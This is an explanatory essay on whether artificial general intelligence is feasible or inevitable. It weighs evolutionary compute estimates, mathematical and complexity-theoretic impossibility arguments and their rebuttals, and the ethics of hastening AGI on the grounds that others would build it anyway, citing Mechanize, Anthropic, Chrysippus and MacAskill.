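The first version doesn't need a computing estimate, but both assume that intelligence was not exceptionally hard to evolve. Our existence is weak evidence for this because of the observation selection effect described earlier. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. If the inhabitants of that one planet reran their own evolution on a computer, the rerun would almost certainly fail to produce intelligence.

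How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. The rule mentioned earlier, that our existence favours theories with more observers, is called the self-indication assumption. In this example, it would multiply the odds of the theory that intelligence evolves easily, against its rival, by about 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

Under the main alternative, the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were chosen at random from all the observers who exist. We can then learn a lot from traits outside our own ancestry. Suppose we think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers. Once we learn that bats have it, the second possibility becomes 100 times as likely as the first.

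The same reasoning applies to the intelligence of crows, elephants and octopuses. Shulman and Bostrom caution that these animals' brains may work in ways that could never develop into human-level intelligence, just as a chess program can beat every person at chess and be useless for anything else. The origin of neurons could also have depended on an unlikely event, but that matters to engineers only if they have to repeat the event. They wouldn't have to repeat the formation of a planet with the right geology, for example. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects weaken the evolutionary argument but don't defeat it.

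### From a rerun of evolution to forecasts

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used similar estimates in a forecast known as Bio Anchors. She made several guesses, based on biology, about how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, then estimated when developers could afford it. One guess was the total computation performed by all animal nervous systems since neurons first evolved. Ahuja and Schmidt report in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* that Cotra put this at 10⁴¹ calculations.

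Ahuja and Schmidt instead calculated an upper limit of 2 × 10⁴⁰ from the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun and the efficiency with which a human body turns energy into computation. Their review also includes far higher estimates. Correcting for observation selection effects could multiply an estimate by up to a million, and simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would take about 10⁶⁰ calculations.

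Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s, which now looks too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, traces most of the error to her estimate of how quickly algorithms would improve. She expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they became about three times as efficient each year. Together with the growth in computing power, this multiplied effective computation by 10.7 a year, rather than the 3.6 she expected. At that rate, a trillionfold increase takes about 12 years instead of about 22. The evolutionary estimate mattered much less, since using only the estimate based on a single human brain would hardly have changed her date.

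AI developers used gradient descent rather than trying to rerun evolution. GPT-3, the most advanced language model in 2020, took about 10²³ calculations to train, a billion billion times fewer than Cotra's evolutionary estimate. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they start from the products of brains that had already evolved. Their success doesn't prove that intelligence is easy to produce from nothing, but AGI doesn't require that. Their success does support the first version of the evolutionary argument, because engineers found a method that needs far less computation than evolution and made substantial progress with it.

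### Whether mathematics can model intelligence

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend their earlier claim that AGI is mathematically impossible. They don't appeal to a soul, and they regard people as entirely physical. Their argument is about what mathematics can describe:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, a human body in its natural and social surroundings.
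2. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially and for limited purposes.
3. Computers can only carry out mathematical models.
4. So no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

They define a complex system as one that keeps evolving, depends on its context and has no stable set of possible states. They say such systems are non-ergodic, which means that following one case for a long time doesn't necessarily give the same average as looking at many cases at once.

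Their example of a process where this fails is a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average across all possible outcomes grows by 5% a round, from £100 to about £13,000 after 100 rounds. But a player who starts with £100, wins 50 rounds and loses 50 ends up with 52p. A few enormous winners pull up the average, so it is a very poor guide to what will happen to any one player.

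Machine learning has a related weakness. Good results on past data guarantee good results later only if the later data come from the same distribution, which means the same kinds of cases turn up as often as before. Landgrebe and Smith think human life never meets this condition, because conversations and situations keep changing in new ways.

They then answer two theoretical objections. The first is based on a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs. They reply that the theorem gives no method for finding the right network, and that human behaviour is not a fixed function. The second is based on the physicist David Deutsch's principle that a universal computer could simulate any finite physical system, including a brain. They reply that the principle is unproved, and that using it would require knowing the state of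 about 10²⁶ interacting particles.

The second reply is a strong objection to copying a particular brain in every detail, but AGI only has to match what people can do, not how they do it. The Wright brothers built an aeroplane without a mathematical model of a bird. The lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that a system will fail, since people also enter new situations without one and often cope. Landgrebe and Smith say that brains can respond well to such situations without preparation. Evolution produced those brains without a model, so the lack of a complete model can't by itself rule out producing another system with the same ability. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a trained network, unlike a brain, is itself a mathematical model. The argument then depends on how well an incomplete model can perform, which experiments can test.

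Landgrebe and Smith distrust the experiments so far. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. OpenAI had checked 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some models could also reproduce solutions from their training data. Leading models at first scored about 23% on a later test, SWE-bench Pro, while similar models scored more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified, but the later test's tasks were also harder. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad tests don't prove AGI impossible, but they predict that better tests will show that machines can't cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training material.

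### A proof that learning is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept for the sake of argument that thinking is a form of computation. They argue that even if a humanlike mind is possible in principle, building one by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the work required grows explosively as the problem gets larger. If each additional bit doubled the work, for example, a problem of 20 bits would take about a million steps and one of 100 bits about 10³⁰.

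In one thought experiment, an engineer called Dr Ingenia has perfect data about what people do in different situations and can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent. The engineer has to find a program, below a certain size, that chooses humanlike behaviour slightly more often than chance would. The method doesn't have to succeed every time.

The proof compares this task with one that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable, on standard assumptions. In Hirahara's problem, a hidden source produces bit strings, each labeled 0 or 1. Either some small program predicts every label, or no small program does noticeably better than chance. The problem is to find out which.

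Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could run it several times on examples from the hidden source and test the resulting programs on new examples. If any program clearly beat chance, a perfect program would exist, and if none did, almost certainly no perfect program would exist. This procedure would solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which contradicts his result. So no fast method exists for Dr Ingenia's task either.

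Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that resembles a human mind in some situations but fails to in far more. They also reject claims that AGI is inevitable, arguing that a search is bound to succeed in practice only if there is a practical way to carry it out.

### Human data and worst cases

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof replaces Dr Ingenia's problem with a more general one. Dr Ingenia has to learn from human behaviour, but the proof requires a method that can learn from any source of data that a fast program can imitate. It therefore shows only that no fast method works for every such source, which computer scientists already knew.

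A problem that is intractable in general can be easy in a particular case. Finding the shortest route through many towns is usually extremely hard, but it is easy if all the towns lie along one road. Human behaviour is one particular source, and it has a lot of structure. When people play chess, for example, their moves follow the rules.

Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would work if photographs and their labels replaced situations and behaviour. Learning to tell dark images from bright ones would then be intractable. So would learning to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, although neural networks were doing this well by 2012.

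Those networks succeeded partly because their design made them good at finding patterns in images. Researchers call such a built-in preference for certain patterns an inductive bias. Guerzhoy argues that a proof about AGI would have to rule out every bias that might make human behaviour easier to learn. Children seem to have such biases, since they learn a language from a few years of hearing people speak.

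Defenders of the proof could try to repair it by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so parts of human behaviour are as hard to learn as anything else. Guerzhoy replies that the written steps could be part of the data, which might make learning much easier. Nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a random key that is missing from the data, so a machine doesn't need this ability to match people.

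*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that a useful definition of general intelligence has to state how often each task occurs, as well as which tasks count. If a definition requires a system to do well in the worst case over every possible task, adding one specially designed task can ruin the system's score.

Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that machines can learn human behaviour efficiently, and he agrees that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable. If he is right, it is still an open question whether known methods can reach AGI.

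### What AI's mathematical discoveries refute

In 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. The Decoder reported in May that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to check and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

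The models could not have copied these answers from their training data, because nobody knew them. Landgrebe and Smith's prediction is therefore false if it covers all new material. They could limit the prediction to complex systems, which would exclude mathematics because it has fixed rules. The discoveries also don't refute their claims about conversation or about adapting to a changing world. A better test of those claims would be to have an AI system run a small business for a year and compare its results with those of human managers. Success would count heavily against the claims, but failure would show only that this system was not good enough.

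Van Rooij and colleagues also claim that AI systems will fail to choose humanlike behaviour even slightly more often than chance. Language models do far better than this on ordinary text. By OpenAI's figures, described earlier, its recent models typically give the correct next token a probability of more than 45%, while a random guess among 100,000 possible tokens would be right 0.001% of the time. The theorem is about how difficulty grows as situations become more complex, so no single test can refute it, but it also can't by itself establish whether the situations people actually face are too complex for a machine to learn.

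Some objections to AI would stand however well it performed. Searle and Block deny that the right behaviour is enough for a mind, and they could still hold this view if a machine proved every open conjecture. Much of what van Rooij and colleagues say about decoys is also a warning to psychologists, who may mistake AI systems for good models of human thought. A program could find a proof in a way that no person would, and so be useless for explaining how mathematicians think.

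Others combine the two kinds of objection. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes an article that argues that AGI has already arrived and responds to complaints that language models lack a sense of self, agency or a model of the world. Researchers can test whether a system carries out long plans and predicts the results of its actions, but how they could test for a sense of self is much less clear.

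### From feasible to inevitable

Even if every impossibility argument fails and known methods are good enough to build AGI, people may never build it. An outcome has to be feasible to be inevitable, but feasibility isn't enough, because people never build many of the machines they could.

In the 1980s American physicists planned the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in an 87-kilometre ring under Texas. Congress cancelled it in 1993, after the project had spent about $2 billion and dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which works on the same principles, later showed that such machines are feasible. But it reaches only about a third of the collision energy planned for the Texas machine, and nobody has built a collider that powerful.

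Chalmers concludes that there will be AI, absent defeaters, meaning unless something prevents it. This could be true even if nobody ever builds AI. Similarly, someone could have correctly said in 1990 that, absent defeaters, there would be a Super Collider in Texas, even though it was never finished because Congress no longer wanted to pay for it.

The completion conjecture is compatible with somebody building an equally powerful collider later. Competition also gives governments and companies much stronger reasons to keep paying for AGI than for a collider. Those reasons make AGI more likely, but they come from economics and politics, not from the fact that AGI can be built.

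## What follows if a technology would arrive anyway

Some people who think AGI is bound to arrive conclude that they may as well help build it. Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, write that "the only real choice" is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it. They accept that people can delay a technology, but they also argue that full automation is desirable because it would bring great wealth and medical cures that could extend billions of lives. Their essay ends by inviting readers to apply for engineering jobs at the company.

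The case for speeding up automation depends on the claim that automation is desirable. If automation is inevitable, that shows only that nobody can prevent it. Someone who expected it to be harmful could accept that it is inevitable and still want it to come as late as possible, as most people do with death. The founders' wish to hurry also assumes that the date matters, and if it does, waiting is a real alternative with its own consequences.

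In an earlier article that Drago quotes, Barnett himself guessed that there was a one in three chance of AGI pushing wages below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. According to Drago, Mechanize expects people to live on government support, investments or charity if that happens.

### The idle argument

Ancient philosophers discussed a similar inference, known as the idle or lazy argument. Cicero, in *On Fate*, written in 44 BC, gives the example of a sick person:

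1. Fate has decided either that you will recover or that you will not.
2. If you are going to recover, you will do so whether or not you call a doctor.
3. If you are not going to recover, you will not do so whether or not you call a doctor.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed that fate determines everything, but he rejected this argument because some outcomes happen only through particular actions. Even if Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he can't wrestle without an opponent. In the same way, fate may include both the recovery and the call to the doctor, and the patient might have died without the call.

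Other outcomes happen whatever a person does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* gives the example that every mortal will die. Cicero's example was the date of Socrates' death, but O'Keefe (2024) points out in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* that the date depends on what Socrates does.

AGI is like the wrestling match, because it cannot arrive unless engineers design it and somebody pays for it. Barnett and colleagues write that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies "regardless of what choices we make now". Taken literally, this claim repeats the mistake in the idle argument. Presumably they are predicting that incentives will lead enough people to choose to build these technologies.

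Drago objects that anyone who truly believed an outcome was inevitable wouldn't need to work for it. Yet Marx wrote a pamphlet to encourage a revolution he thought history guaranteed, and Mechanize is recruiting people to help build technology it considers inevitable. Chrysippus's reply also applies here, since Marx could have expected pamphlets to help bring about the revolution. But a recruiter who gives this answer has to admit that the outcome depends on enough people agreeing to join.

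It may still not depend on any particular recruit. A patient who needs a doctor can live in a city with 50 of them.

### If somebody else would do it

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) argues that the difference a person makes in a job is the value of their work minus the value of the work their replacement would have done. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and the next candidate would have saved nine, hiring the first saves only one more life a week.

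MacAskill also applies this to harmful jobs. His main example is Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. But MacAskill does not defend careers such as contract killing. He also grants that a person with deep moral objections to chemical weapons may have a strong reason to refuse a job making them, even if someone more enthusiastic will take it.

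Schindler's case supports taking a harmful job to do less harm than the next person would, but not doing the work as well as possible, which is presumably what Mechanize wants from its engineers.

Good AI researchers are also hard to replace. Drago notes that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and reportedly raised the offer after being turned down. A company probably wouldn't pay that much if the next candidate were nearly as good. Even if somebody else would have filled the job, that person may have had to leave another AI company to take it, so a new recruit can still add to the field's total talent.

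When each member of a group is replaceable, the group may wrongly conclude that it can't delay a technology. Suppose five companies would complete AGI at six-month intervals, starting in January 2030, and nobody else could do it before 2040. If the first company withdraws, AGI arrives six months later. If one of the others withdraws instead, the date doesn't change. But if all five withdraw, AGI arrives at least ten years later. Each company would achieve little by stopping alone, so people who want a long delay need all five to agree to stop.

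People consider how replaceable someone was when they assign blame. Wu and Gerstenberg propose in *If not me, then who?* that people imagine somebody else in that person's place and ask how likely it is that the outcome would have been different. This describes how people judge, which may not be how they should judge. If ten people offer to drive a getaway car, each is easy to replace, but the one who drives has still helped rob the bank.

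### What six months could change

Suppose developer A would complete AGI in January 2030 and developer B in July. If A withdraws, both the date and the developer change.

| What is at stake | Effect of the delay | Effect of the change of developer |
|---|---|---|
| Health | New treatments arrive six months later | B may give medicine more or less priority |
| Risk of disaster | Researchers and governments have more time to prepare | B may be more or less careful |
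| Work | People keep their jobs for longer | B may prefer to assist workers or to replace them |
| Power | A different government may be in office | Different owners, perhaps in another country, control the system |
| Later AI | Other companies have time to catch up | They may copy B's design and safety methods |

Some invented numbers show how much could depend on this. If AGI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, a six-month delay would result in 5 million deaths. If AGI might also kill all 8 billion people, a delay that reduces that risk by about 0.06 percentage points would prevent as many deaths, on average, as it causes. Reducing the risk from 10% to 9% would prevent 80 million deaths on average, far more than the 5 million from the delay. But if B is careless enough to raise the risk to 11% despite the extra time, A's withdrawal would result in 85 million more deaths on average,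 including those 5 million.

A's withdrawal could also change how B behaves. A's researchers might join B and shorten the delay, or B might slow down because nobody is close behind. In an interview that a commenter quotes under Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Holden Karnofsky considers what a company should do if it is unsure whether its AI is dangerous, and he thinks the main question is what pausing could accomplish. Other companies might stop too and governments might act, or everybody might laugh and carry on.

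Anthropic justifies its own work by arguing that its participation changes who develops the technology. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) calls the company's strategy a bet that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) adds that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it simply let the least cautious developers catch up. A commenter asked which developers Anthropic meant, which matters because all five companies in the earlier example could believe they were the most careful, and at most one would be right. The bet also fails if Anthropic's participation speeds up its rivals enough to cancel the benefit of its care.

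Carlsmith joined Anthropic even though he thinks there is at least a 10% chance that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's future. He believes no private company should be able to impose that risk, and he supports efforts to restrain every developer. These views are consistent, because someone can want everybody to stop while expecting that, for now, they won't.

### Technocalvinism and Keller's reply

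Drago calls Mechanize's position technocalvinism, after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born whom to save and whom to damn. He uses the term for the belief that people cannot change how technology develops and so are not to blame for what they build. He argues that people remain responsible for what they do whatever their incentives, and he compares blaming the incentives to saying one was just following orders.

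Drago adds that AI itself owes a great deal to particular choices. Google published the transformer paper even though keeping it secret might have been more profitable, donors gave money to OpenAI without expecting a return, and OpenAI released ChatGPT even though most of its staff doubted it would succeed. He thinks such choices brought general intelligence decades closer. Nobody knows how soon others would have done the same things, but if it would have taken even a few more years, the people who made these choices were not easy to replace.

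Some people expect a bad result and build the technology anyway because somebody else would. The charge of escaping blame fits them better than it fits Barnett and colleagues, who think full automation will be good and are proud to speed it up.

In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller accepts much more of Mechanize's determinism than Drago does. Keller thinks that how a society produces its goods largely predicts what kind of society it will be. Rice farmers, for example, depend on shared irrigation, while wheat suits family farms. This view makes Keller more worried about AI, because governments that no longer need their citizens' work may have little reason to treat them well.

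Keller also argues that how a change happens matters even if the change is certain. The British Empire was going to break up, but its colonies became independent in very different ways. Canada and Australia gained independence gradually, while in India millions of people lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died. With AI, the pace matters because speeding it up gives societies less time to prepare.

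Keller accepts that delay can do harm, since holding back self-driving cars, for instance, would lead to more deaths. But Keller argues that people who want to go faster should defend the speed itself and stop acting like "innocent agents of gravity". This argument is harder for Mechanize to answer than Drago's, because it holds even if full automation is inevitable.

### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

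One form of Popper's Oedipus effect is the "self-fulfilling prophecy". Merton, the sociologist who studied multiple discoveries, coined the term in 1948. His example was a financially sound bank that fails because customers hear it is failing and withdraw their money.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie applied this idea to Moore's law in the 1990s. He argued that chips kept improving at a steady pace partly because chip makers expected them to. Each company expected its rivals to overtake it if it slowed down, so it invested enough to keep up. The industry also published roadmaps that set out what each generation of chips would require and when.

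A shared timetable helps because a new generation of chips needs many suppliers to be ready together. If ten suppliers each have a 90% chance of being on time, the chance that all ten will be is only 35%. If the timetable leads each supplier to invest enough to raise its own chance to 99%, the joint chance rises to 90%.

Expecting a technology to succeed isn't always enough to make it succeed, though. In the 1960s airlines took out options on more than 70 Concordes because they expected supersonic travel to become normal, but only 14 entered service.

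Belief that AGI is inevitable could affect investment, rivalry and policy in the same way. It is hard to measure the effect, because real progress in AI makes people both more confident and more willing to spend. Several kinds of evidence would help:

- For investment, researchers could look for investors who saw the same technical results but different forecasts, and compare how much they spent.
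- For rivalry, they could look for records of a government or company speeding up because it wrongly believed that a rival was close. The United States built the atomic bomb partly out of fear of a German one. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project, but his colleagues continued and tested a bomb in July 1945.
- For policy, they could give officials the same facts about AI, tell a random half that AGI is inevitable, and compare their support for regulation. This would measure opinions, though, and officials may act differently when they have to make a real decision.

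People who think AGI is coming may decide that regulation is either pointless or urgent. Altman and Amodei both expect extremely powerful AI, and in November 2026 both proposed limits on its development.

### Inevitability as rhetoric

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, examines how AI companies talk about the future. He closely compares two essays from autumn 2024, one of about 1,000 words by Altman and one of about 10,000 by Amodei, and finds four techniques in both:

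- The writer distances himself from prophecy and hype, then makes sweeping predictions.
- He presents AGI as the next stage of history, when it actually depends on decisions by particular companies and investors.
- He admits that there are risks but lets them change little in his optimistic picture.
- He describes a future that seems to require companies like his, without discussing their commercial interests.

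Altman, for example, sums up decades of competing research and investment in the three words "deep learning worked". Barkett thinks this makes the result sound like a fact of nature.

Some of his evidence is weaker. He quotes Amodei as writing that humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Amodei is writing about politics there rather than AGI, and he explicitly avoids claiming that the trend is inevitable.

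Barkett argues that rival companies would normally try to sound different, so the similarity probably reflects the position they share. He accepts that imitation and market pressure may also contribute. As with multiple discoveries, the two cases are less independent than they look, because Amodei worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. Barkett also does not compare them with a similar company that avoids these techniques, and he did not study whether readers believed the essays.

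The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, argues that talk of AGI attracts investment, feeds rivalry between the United States and China, and gives governments an excuse not to regulate the AI that already exists. It thinks warnings about human extinction have much the same effect, because they also make AI seem all-powerful.

AI Now supports this with examples and quotations, which show that people use these arguments but not how much the arguments affect their decisions. One example is DARPA's programme to build thinking machines, mentioned earlier. Fear of Japan helped to justify spending a billion dollars on the programme, but it failed, so a promised technology can attract funding without being built.

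AI Now's doubts about AGI itself are badly out of date. It cites a survey from early 2025 in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. It also repeats the claim that AI can only remix what people have already made, but AI's mathematical discoveries in 2026 contradict this.

If companies benefit from saying that AGI is inevitable, that is a good reason to check the claim, but not to assume it is false. By Todd's count, company leaders forecast AI progress better than the public did, so anyone who ignored them because of their financial interest would have made worse predictions. Critics such as Drago can have commercial interests too.

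If belief in AGI helps bring it about, the forecast that AGI will arrive can come true even if AGI was not inevitable. The customers who predicted that Merton's bank would fail were right, but the bank would have survived if nobody had believed them.
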